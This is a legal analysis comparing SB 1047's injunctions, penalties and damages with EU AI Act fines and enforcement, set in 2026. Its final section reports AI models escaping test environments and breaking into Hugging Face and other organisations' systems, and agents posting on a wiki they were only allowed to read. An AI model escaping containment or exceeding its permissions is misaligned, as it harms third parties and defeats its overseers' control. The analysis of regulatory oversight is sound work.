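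The definition was broader in the California Legislature's version of 5 June 2024, which included copies held by cluster operators as well as the developer's own, with a convoluted exception for some licensed models. Open-source developers feared that they would have to build a remote off switch into software they gave away. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed a simpler definition that would let developers put the switch in the hardware that ran the model, and wrote that downloaded models would "not contain an immutable kill switch". Lawmakers later specified that the definition also covered the original model only if the developer controlled it.

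### How the enforcement clause changed

Early versions of SB 1047 named much harsher remedies than the final version. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis (2024), the March text let the Attorney General seek the full shutdown of a model or the deletion of its weights. These remedies were available only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while civil penalties did not depend on harm.

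Until June, SB 1047 required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Assembly committee worried that this only required them to try not to release it, so it amended the bill to prohibit release outright. Wiener also agreed to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to restructure the enforcement clause.

The California Legislature's 3 July version of the bill would have let a court order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model, again only after harm or if there was an imminent risk. It also removed a transition rule that would have prevented courts from ordering deletion for violations before 2026. In August, lawmakers dropped the list of orders and made harm a condition for penalties instead of injunctions.

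| Version | Condition for an injunction | Shutdown and deletion | Condition for the main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Harm or imminent threat | Both named | Any violation |
| 3 July 2024 | Harm or imminent risk | Both named | Any violation from 2026 |
| Final text | Any violation | Neither named | Harm or imminent risk, from 2026 |

The August amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, issued safety guidance and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. It would have charged developers fees to cover its costs. The division could not have ordered a shutdown under any of these versions of the bill, so removing it reduced the state's expertise more than its power. Without the division, the Attorney General would have had to hire specialists or borrow them from elsewhere to judge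 whether a test result was alarming.

The division would also have issued guidance on which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency, and on what the Governor could then order. The Governor's emergency powers come from other legislation and did not depend on this guidance. No one has tested whether those powers extend to shutting down a model.

Anthropic had asked for many of these changes. In its letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to enforce detailed standards before any harm. Applying its own safety policy to a product launch for the first time had "uncovered many ambiguities", it wrote, and state agencies could easily be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. It wanted the state to act before harm in only three situations:

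- a developer failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, the content of which would be up to the developer;
- a developer made materially false statements about its protocol;
- there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

It also asked lawmakers to abolish the division, drop the duties on computing clusters, and replace deletion with what it called "Full Securing". Under that remedy, a developer would delete all copies of the weights except a few kept under very strong security.

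Anthropic got what it wanted on the division and much of what it wanted on penalties. Lawmakers removed deletion from the text but did not adopt the proposed replacement. They kept the duties on clusters, including the shutdown capability. On injunctions, the amendments went against Anthropic, because the state no longer had to show harm or imminent risk. In August, Anthropic nonetheless described pre-harm enforcement as "substantially narrowed" overall and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

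A developer could have argued that lawmakers removed the words about shutdown and deletion to stop courts from ordering either. California judges sometimes draw such conclusions from deleted text. The argument is weak for shutdown, because lawmakers still required developers to be able to shut a model down, and Calvin described the change to injunctions as a simplification that brought the bill closer to existing law. The argument is stronger for deletion, which is irreversible and which the final bill does not mention. A judge who wanted to prevent the use of a dangerous model would probably have ordered the developer to stop running it and secure the weights, which is close to what Anthropic had proposed.

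### Whether the state could still act before harm

Some critics thought the August amendments had severely weakened the bill. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), in *California SB 1047*, wrote that the Attorney General could now sue a developer only after its model had caused harm. They compared this to holding an oil company to account for negligent drilling only after a spill. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reported that the state could seek an injunction only "after an event".

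This is wrong about the bill that the legislature passed. The state could seek an injunction before there was any harm or imminent risk, but it could not collect the main penalties until there was. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* distinguishes the two more clearly, reporting the new limits on civil actions and noting that the Attorney General could also seek injunctive relief. Anthropic, which had good reason to welcome a rule against state action before harm, complained that the bill lacked one.

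The critics have a point that the amendments weakened deterrence. Under the July text, a developer that skipped its safety tests would have risked a large penalty from 2026 even if no harm followed. Under the final text, unless the violation posed an imminent risk, the Attorney General would mostly have been limited to getting an order to do the tests, perhaps with legal costs. The state could still have stopped a release it knew about, but developers would have had less reason to comply if they thought the state would not notice a violation.

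### Constitutional objections

A developer facing an injunction would have challenged the law itself as well as the evidence. Developers could also have sued before the Attorney General acted, because companies can ask a federal court to block a state law before anyone enforces it. The trade group NetChoice did this with California's law on the design of online services for children.

The most serious objection to an injunction would have been that it violated free speech. American courts treat computer code as speech and are very reluctant to ban speech before it takes place. A developer would have argued that publishing a model's weights is like publishing a book, and that the model's answers are speech too.

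The state could have cited *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003) in reply. In that case, a man had posted software for unlocking DVDs. The California Supreme Court agreed that the software was speech, but held that a judge could still forbid him to post it if he had broken trade secret law, because the order was not aimed at any idea he was expressing. A year later, an appeals court lifted the injunction because the software was already widely available online. The developer of an open model could have made the same argument once enough people had downloaded the model.

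The outcome would probably have depended on the kind of danger. If a model attacks a power station by itself, the state is regulating what the model does, and its case is strong. If the model only explains how to build a weapon, the state is objecting to the content of information, and courts apply a far stricter test. Even so, in 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, though the government dropped the case six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere. Courts also have not settled whether a model's output is speech at all. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that stage of the case, that a chatbot's output was speech.

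SB 1047's reporting duties might have been more vulnerable to legal challenge than its release ban. In August and September 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in two cases that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making online companies report on harmful content. Developers would have cited both rulings against the duty to publish protocols and assess critical harms. The state would have answered that it was asking about the safety of a product, as it might ask a chemical company, not about anyone's opinions. If the developers had won, the Attorney General could still have sought injunctions but would have lost much of the evidence to support them.

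The objection about interstate commerce is that one state should not regulate the whole country's AI industry. The US Supreme Court weakened such arguments in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) by upholding a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. SB 1047 also treated Californian and outside developers alike, which helped the state's case. But the pork law applied only to sales in California, whereas the release ban had no geographical limit.

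A judge could plausibly have blocked a company based in California, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, from releasing a model anywhere, since the company would be making the release decision inside the state. For a company in Texas, an order limited to users in California would have been legally safer. Even then, the company might have had to delay its national launch if it could not reliably exclude Californians.

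Federal preemption means that federal law overrides conflicting state law. SB 1047 expressly accepted this in section 22609, and it made an exception where its requirements would strictly conflict with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would "duplicate the federal efforts". This was a policy argument, since duplication does not make a state law invalid. In 2024, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models that the bill could conflict with.

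The political risk grew in December 2025, when President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Five months earlier, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. An executive order cannot override a state statute without support from an act of Congress or the Constitution. Still, a California injunction that kept a leading American model off the market would have been an obvious target for the task force, and the federal government would probably have supported the developer in court.

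## EU fines and SB 1047's civil penalties

Only the provider can carry out a market order, so the Commission relies on the threat of a fine to make the provider comply. In California, a judge could have held a developer in contempt for defying an injunction, and the state could also have sought civil penalties and damages. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's worldwide sales, while the maximum for SB 1047's main penalty would have risen with the cost of training the model. Which maximum is higher depends on the company, and the answer can change from year to year if the company is growing quickly.

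### What the Commission can fine

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies when a provider:

- breaches the Act's rules on general-purpose models;
- ignores a request for documents or information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
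- fails to comply with a measure under Article 93, such as a market order;
- does not give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Article 99(5) sets a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for giving misleading information to national authorities and certification bodies, as a chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows. Since August 2026 it has also covered misleading the AI Office about an AI system. Christoph applies this ceiling to providers that withhold information or refuse access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. A company that misled the office about its chatbot would therefore risk a fine of up to 1% of its turnover, or up to 3% if the misleading information concerned the underlying model.

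The single ceiling on fines helps the Commission, because proving that a company withheld its test results is much easier than proving that its model poses a systemic risk. A provider that hides alarming results could be fined as much for hiding them as for the danger itself.

The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. EU competition law has the same requirement, which is not hard to meet there. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a company could be fined even though its lawyers had wrongly advised it that its conduct was legal. An AI provider would have a better excuse if it had relied on the Commission's own guidelines.

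When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the fine is proportionate. It must also consider any commitments the provider made in a structured dialogue or by signing the Code of Practice. Article 101 has no formula for calculating the fine from these factors. Under similar laws, the Commission has often stayed far below the maximum. In April 2025, for example, it fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest digital platforms. The fine was less than 0.2% of Apple's annual turnover, while the law allows up to 10%.

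For a company with a turnover below €500 million, 3% is less than €15 million, so the fixed sum is the maximum fine. This could exceed a start-up's annual sales. Article 99, which covers fines for other breaches of the Act, caps small companies' fines at the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum. The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended that protection to somewhat larger firms. Article 101 has no equivalent, so a small provider has to rely on the principle of proportionality.

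### The fining procedure

The Commission can request documents, evaluate a model and issue a market order before it opens fining proceedings. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic but had so far only sent requests for information.

Once proceedings are open, the European Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. Under the Commission's procedural regulation, the provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, which companies do get in EU competition cases.

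The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. Its own staff get the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the evidence unredacted, provided they keep it confidential, even from the provider. Neither the provider nor its advisers can see the Commission's internal papers.

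The regulation sets no deadline for a decision. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. A decision about an AI model might take a similar time, and few models remain a company's main product for two years.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, or five years from the end of the conduct if it is continuing. The five years start again if the Commission requests information, requests access to a model, invites the provider to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. If a provider withheld test results until June 2027, the Commission would have until June 2032 to fine it, but a new request in June 2030 would extend that to June 2035. Further steps could extend the deadline to June 2037 at the latest, not counting any time the case spends in court.

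An appeal carries some risk for the provider, because the EU courts can increase a fine as well as reduce it. In competition cases, companies can usually give the Commission a bank guarantee while they appeal instead of paying the fine. If the Commission also accepts guarantees for AI Act fines, a provider might not pay until several years after the infringement. The Commission has five years to collect a fine once the decision becomes final.

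### Daily penalties

The Commission almost certainly has no power to impose daily penalties over a model. These penalties, which EU law calls "periodic penalty payments", grow until the company complies. The term appears once in Article 101, in the passage on setting the amount, and again in the procedural regulation's rules on limitation periods. But a penalty needs a clear basis in the Act itself, and the sentence in Article 101 that gives the Commission its power mentions only fines.

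In the recent Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council provided for daily penalties in the new Article 75c but made no similar change to Article 101. Article 75c lists the grounds for these penalties in detail, including ignoring an information request, obstructing an inspection and breaking a binding commitment, but it covers only AI systems, such as a provider's own chatbot.

The omission matters because daily penalties are effective against a company that has already decided it can accept a fine. In 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to share technical information with rivals. Microsoft took more than three years to comply fully, and the Commission imposed over €1.1 billion in periodic penalties. In June 2025, Apple announced changes to its App Store terms in the EU just before the Commission could begin imposing daily penalties on it.

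### Civil penalties under SB 1047

Section 22606(a)(1) of SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a developer's first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the covered model, and at 30% for any later violation. The calculation would have used average cloud prices at the time of training, so Google, which trains models on its own chips, could not have lowered the penalty by showing that it had paid less.

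Because of the bill's $100 million cost condition, the lowest possible ceilings for a newly trained model were $10 million and $30 million. For a fine-tuned model, they could have been as low as $1 million and $3 million if a court had counted only the cost of the fine-tuning.

The state could have collected this penalty only for a violation that caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, so an attack that did $1 million of damage would have been enough. But the violation had to cause the harm. If a developer filed its yearly statement late and someone then used its model to attack a hospital, the late filing almost certainly would not have caused the attack.

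The bill did not define "imminent". In the power-station example, the state would have had a good case if the model was on sale and attackers were already trying to get past its filters. It would have had a weaker one if the dangerous ability had appeared only in the company's own tests and release was months away.

The bill also left open what counted as a "subsequent violation". A developer would have argued that the 30% rate applied only after a court had found an earlier violation. The Attorney General could have answered that skipping a risk assessment and then releasing a dangerous model were two violations, with penalties of up to 10% for the first and 30% for the second. Counting each further day of sales as a new violation would have produced enormous penalties, and a court would probably have wanted clearer wording before doing that.

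Operators of large computing clusters would have faced much smaller penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one, and $10 million in total for related violations. Even $10 million would have been a minor expense for a large cloud company. The same scale would have applied to auditors, in most cases only if they broke the rules intentionally or recklessly. These penalties did not require that a violation cause harm. Violations of the whistleblower protections would have carried the existing Labor Code penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation.

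The Attorney General might have avoided SB 1047's harm condition by suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each unlawful business act. A single case can involve a very large number of acts. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted each misleading communication as a separate violation. A developer would have argued that the legislature had deliberately limited penalties to harmful violations, and it is hard to predict which side would have won.

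### Damages and corporate groups

SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General recover "monetary damages", with no upper limit. The bill did not specify whose losses counted. The state's most natural claim would have been for its own losses, such as the cost of emergency services after an attack. Residents and businesses would have had no right to sue under the bill, but they could have sued for negligence and used the developer's violation as evidence.

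Punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the victim's loss, would have required clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. For a company, a senior officer or manager must have taken part in the conduct, authorised it or approved it. SB 1047's signed yearly statement could have helped show what management knew. The US Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If compensation were $500 million, punitive damages could therefore have reached $4.5 billion.

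The Commission cannot award damages, so victims in the EU have to sue in national courts. There, a new product liability directive will treat software as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026. People will be able to claim for injury and damage to private property without proving fault, but the directive does not cover businesses' losses.

SB 1047 would have voided any clause in a developer's terms of service that passed its liability on to customers. The bill's rule on corporate structures that frustrate an injunction would also have applied to penalties and damages. If a group had put a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets to avoid liability, the state could have collected the whole sum from the parent company. Proving that the group meant to avoid liability would have been difficult if it had an ordinary tax or investment reason for its structure.

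Article 101 of the AI Act leaves unclear whether the maximum fine can be based on the turnover of the provider's whole corporate group. It refers to the provider's turnover, while Article 99 uses "undertaking", which in EU competition law can mean a whole group. The Commission would probably argue that group turnover counts under Article 101 too, since a group could otherwise reduce its maximum fine by moving its models into a subsidiary with low sales. The provider would answer that lawmakers used a different word and that courts should read penalties narrowly.

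### Comparing the ceilings

SB 1047 would have capped civil penalties at 10% of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for a later one. The EU's percentage ceiling on fines is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding year.

- For a first violation, California's ceiling is higher if 0.1C > 0.03T, which means C > 0.3T.
- For a later violation, it is higher if 0.3C > 0.03T, which means C > 0.1T.

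Developers seldom publish C. As a rough guide, suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Then 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, and $1 billion buys about 7 × 10^26 operations. The table assumes a $1 billion training run for the two large companies, which is a high estimate given Kaplan's figures for the Claude models.

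Anthropic's turnover has grown so fast that the choice of year changes the result. The *Private Company Research Note*, an unofficial analysis, puts its 2025 revenue at about $4.5 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026). By the end of October, its sales were running at about $81 billion a year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). These figures suggest revenue of roughly $50 billion for 2026.

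| Company | T | C | EU ceiling | California, first violation | California, later violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on 2025 sales | $4.5 billion | $1 billion | $135 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| Anthropic, on estimated 2026 sales | $50 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | $100 million | $300 million |
| Alphabet, on 2025 sales | $400 billion | $1 billion | $12 billion | $100 million | $300 million |
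| Hypothetical start-up | $20 million | $150 million | $17 million | $15 million | $45 million |

In competition law, the "preceding" year is the one before the fining decision. If the same applies here, a fine on Anthropic would be capped at about $135 million in December 2026 and at eleven times that in January 2027. The higher cap is the relevant one because the Commission has not yet opened proceedings. California's ceiling for a first violation would match it only if a single model cost $15 billion to train. That is about four-fifths of the $18.8 billion that the research firm Sacra reports Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, including the cost of serving customers.

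The start-up's maximum EU fine is the fixed €15 million, or $17.25 million at $1.15 to the euro. That is 86% of its annual sales, though a fine that large would probably be disproportionate for anything short of a grave breach. If the start-up's model had cost $90 million to train, SB 1047 would not have applied.

California's formula would therefore have been hardest on companies that spend heavily on training and have few sales. That description fit several AI developers in 2024 better than it fits the leading ones now. The EU's percentage-based fines rise with a company's sales, with a one-year delay.

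### Paying and continuing to sell

At $81 billion a year, Anthropic takes in about $220 million a day. SB 1047's maximum penalty would equal about 11 hours of revenue for a first violation and about 32 hours for a later one. An EU fine of $1.5 billion would equal about a week of revenue.

However, a market order would affect only EU sales, and only part of that revenue is profit. Suppose a fifth of Anthropic's revenue comes from the EU, the model in question brings in half of that, and the company keeps 40% after paying for computing. The 40% is close to its overall figure for the third quarter, but the other two numbers are guesses. The model would then earn about $3.2 billion a year in the EU, enough to cover a $1.5 billion fine in less than six months. If the case took two years, the model would earn about $6.5 billion in that time. The maximum fine by then would be about $2.4 billion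 if sales stayed at October's level.

This somewhat overstates the gain from defiance, because some customers would switch to the company's other models if it withdrew this one. But it is also based on the maximum fine, and a fine that was the same share of turnover as Apple's would cost Anthropic well under $200 million.

The company could probably afford a large fine. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that it lost $42 billion in 2025, but that $34 billion of the loss was an accounting charge. According to Sacra, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes reports that the company has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. These commitments leave less cash for a large fine, but they also make withdrawing a model expensive, because the company has to pay for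 most of the computing capacity even if it has no customers to use it.

Repeated fines could make defiance unprofitable. A provider that still refuses to comply after a first fine commits a new infringement, and Article 101 does not limit how often the Commission can fine it. Each fine needs new findings and another chance for the provider to reply, but continued refusal would be simple to prove, and a case might take months instead of years. In the example, the model earns 4% of the company's worldwide sales. One maximum fine a year would take 3% and leave the company ahead, but two would take 6%, more than the model earns. Daily penalties at the 5% rate that applies to AI systems would also exceed the model's earnings, without requiring a new case each time.

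A fine can also hurt a company in ways that don't depend on the amount. Banks and public bodies might stop using a model that the Commission had ordered off the market. Anthropic, which filed its *Form S-1* (2026) in October to sell shares to the public, would have to explain to investors any decision to defy a regulator. These pressures are probably stronger than the fine for a company that sells mainly to businesses. They would have less effect on a developer with few European customers or assets, and the Commission would also struggle to collect a fine from such a developer.

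Damages after a catastrophe could be far larger than any of these penalties. If a model caused a $10 billion attack on the power grid, compensation alone would exceed Anthropic's operating cash flow for the first nine months of 2026, and punitive damages could bankrupt it. But before an attack, a company would multiply that sum by its probability. In the earlier example, the expected damage was only $50 million a year. A purely financial calculation would therefore lead the company to pay for better filters and keep selling a model that earns $3.2 billion.

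The prospect of damages also deters a company less if it could not pay them. A $100 million judgment would bankrupt the start-up in the table just as a $10 billion one would, so the start-up has no extra financial reason to guard against the larger disaster. SB 1047 did not require developers to carry insurance, so the victims of a small developer's model might have won their case and recovered very little. An insurance requirement would also have given insurers a reason to check developers' safeguards.

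## The first enforcement steps and the dispute over models still in testing

The Commission used its new powers over general-purpose models within about three weeks of getting them, but has mostly asked questions. As of 6 December 2026 it had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies under the most scrutiny. Models from both had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model that a company is still testing.

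### The incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the breach to the public and to the AI Office, as Herbosch (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. By the end of July, Anthropic had announced that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and accessed the systems of three outside organisations without permission.

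Two earlier incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, became public in September. In May, thousands of these agents posted about 18,000 messages on a German-language wiki that they only had permission to read, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Also that month, the agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. The independent researchers who revealed this on 11 September said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the researchers' claim and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information.

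### The first requests for information

Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU and who therefore probably knows first-hand, dates the first formal requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This fits what Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August: the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) dates her confirmation to 29 August, but Euractiv had already published its interview by then.

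The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft by people or by an AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. According to Euractiv, these companies had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions.

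The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company does not have to answer a simple request, and the Commission must follow up with a formal decision before it can fine the company for not answering. Euractiv describes a similar procedure under the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request before it fines a provider for not answering. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, including the first, so the Commission has started more gently than it had to.

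Mätzler reports that the AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models. The office appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

### Which incidents OpenAI reported

The reporting duty in Article 55 covers only serious incidents. OpenAI reported one of its three known incidents to the AI Office and did not report another. Sources disagree about the third.

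| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-language wiki | May 2026 | 4 September | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems | May 2026 | 11 September | None as of 18 September |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | July | Yes |

On 7 September, in response to questions about the wiki, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, takes this to mean a report about the wiki. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report, in which case his statement and Euractiv's could both be right.

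The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that it had received no formal report of the RubyGems incident, although it knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that the unwanted messages on the wiki were not a serious incident under the Act, which defines one by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also requires a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. This clearly covers the Hugging Face breach. Whether it covers RubyGems depends on how far the agents went, which OpenAI and the researchers dispute. Herbosch argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

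Regnier warned providers that reports are "not just a tick-box". On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed more cases of models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal system for reporting them faster.

### From a public warning to possible proceedings

At the Commission's daily briefing on 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen, who quotes the remarks from the news agency AFP, considers it new that the Commission is publicly raising recall in connection with specific incidents.

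The remarks had no legal effect and did not start the notice period for a market order.

By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was already testing two of the leading models. Cornelißen's timeline for 10 September records that it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The testing was probably not an evaluation under Article 92, because in December the Commission still described its formal action against the two companies as requests for information only.

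It is uncertain when OpenAI and Anthropic received their first formal requests. Huxiu lists both among the August recipients, but the Commission had not named any companies then. Virkkunen had told Euractiv that some providers did not get a request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. In mid-September the Commission still would not say whether the two companies had received one. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that Virkkunen had confirmed this in an interview and that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

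*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the broadcaster Euronews found OpenAI and Anthropic had first handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. Stanciuc dates the formal requests to October. Most likely, the companies cooperated informally through September and received the requests shortly before Virkkunen named the two companies.

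Also on 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about the incidents. According to the European Commission, the other topics were whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. In her opening remarks, Virkkunen said the first requests also covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

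In November the journalist Maximilian Henning reported that the Commission had asked both companies for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the questions:

- how many incidents there had been, and where they affected the EU;
- how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- what the companies knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

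On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission replied that it was still assessing the companies' answers. Stanciuc's account of 6 December does not mention any decision to open proceedings.

### Whether the AI Act covers the tests

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of an AI model before a company places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception, which recital 97 repeats. Huxiu notes that the definition of a provider also depends on placing a model on the market, and concludes from these provisions together that a company may have no duties for an unreleased model, however dangerous. The lawyers Constantin cites also think the exemption means the Act does not cover testing.

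People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The text of the Act gives this argument some support:

- Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model.
- Recital 115 says that a provider should report a serious incident that the development or use of its model causes.
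- Recital 97 says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" under the Act.
- A provider must notify the Commission when it learns that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold, which can be long before release.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code. Its signatories recognise that they should manage systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release.

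For a model that a company never releases, the exemption is still the stronger argument. Article 2(8) excludes testing and development before release from the whole Act, and a recital cannot override an article. A court could also interpret "development" in Article 55 consistently with the exemption, as requiring a company that releases a model to have dealt with the risks that arose while building it. The Commission would have to persuade the court that lawmakers meant to regulate development directly, even though the Act's other rules for models depend on release.

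However, the exemption ends when a model reaches the market. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) identifies one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already available in the EU, OpenAI had to meet the full duties for it, and a test after release was not exempt.

The Commission's guidelines generally treat a provider's updates as part of the same model, so an unreleased version of a released model could count as a model on the market. This reading helps providers keep the grace period for older models, but it would hurt them in the dispute over models still in testing.

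If the company released the tested model later, the Commission could examine the risk assessment that accompanied the release. A company that knew its model had broken into another organisation would have to explain how it had dealt with that danger before selling the model. The infringement would be an inadequate assessment at release rather than the break-in itself. This is probably the Commission's safest argument, since recital 97 states that the exemption does not excuse a provider from complying once it releases a model.

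Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The Hugging Face breach took place in the real world, but it does not fit this definition well because the escape was accidental. The wiki case fits better, because OpenAI's agents had permission to visit the live site, but the definition refers to AI systems and might not help the Commission with a model.

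The dates cause a separate problem. All four known incidents happened before the Commission's powers began in August, so a fine for a breach that ended before then would be open to challenge. The November questions seem well suited to avoiding this problem, because they ask how the companies changed their practices afterwards, which lets the Commission look for a failure that continued after August. If a company should have reported an incident in May and still had not done so in September, that could count as a continuing failure, provided the Act covered the test.

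OpenAI's report about Hugging Face weakens any later claim by OpenAI that it had no duty to report incidents in testing. OpenAI could still make that claim, because a cautious company may report an incident without accepting that the law requires it to.

### When a company uses a model internally

A company can finish testing a model and use it for its own work without selling it. Recital 97 says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

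Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to write the software that runs its public chatbot. The Commission could argue that this work is essential to a service and that the model is therefore on the market. The company would answer that its engineers could write the software without the model. If the model broke into another organisation and exposed personal data, the company could no longer claim that its internal use had no effect on people's rights. But it could still argue under recital 97 that the model was in use only for research, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary work in a company whose product is AI.

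### The same facts under SB 1047

SB 1047 had no general exemption for research, but it might not have covered all the models. OpenAI does not publish how much computation it used to train its own, and judging by Kaplan's figures, the model in Anthropic's incident may have fallen below the bill's original threshold.

If the models were above both the computation and cost thresholds, the developer's duties would have begun before training, whether or not it meant to sell them. The Attorney General could have compared the developer's safety and security protocol with what happened during the tests.

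Huxiu reports that outside safety experts found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during testing in May but let training continue. If OpenAI's protocol had required a pause after such a warning, the Attorney General would have needed to prove only that OpenAI had broken its own rules. If the protocol had not addressed such warnings, the state would have had to argue that the protocol itself was inadequate.

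The ban in section 22603(c) would have been harder to use. It exempted the use of a covered model for training and "reasonable evaluation", and a cybersecurity test is ordinary evaluation. The state could have argued that a test with weak containment was not reasonable, but it would also have had to show an unreasonable risk of critical harm. There is no evidence that the breach of Hugging Face caused anywhere near $500 million of damage, so the state's case would have rested on what the same model might do next time, for example if it reached a hospital or a power company.

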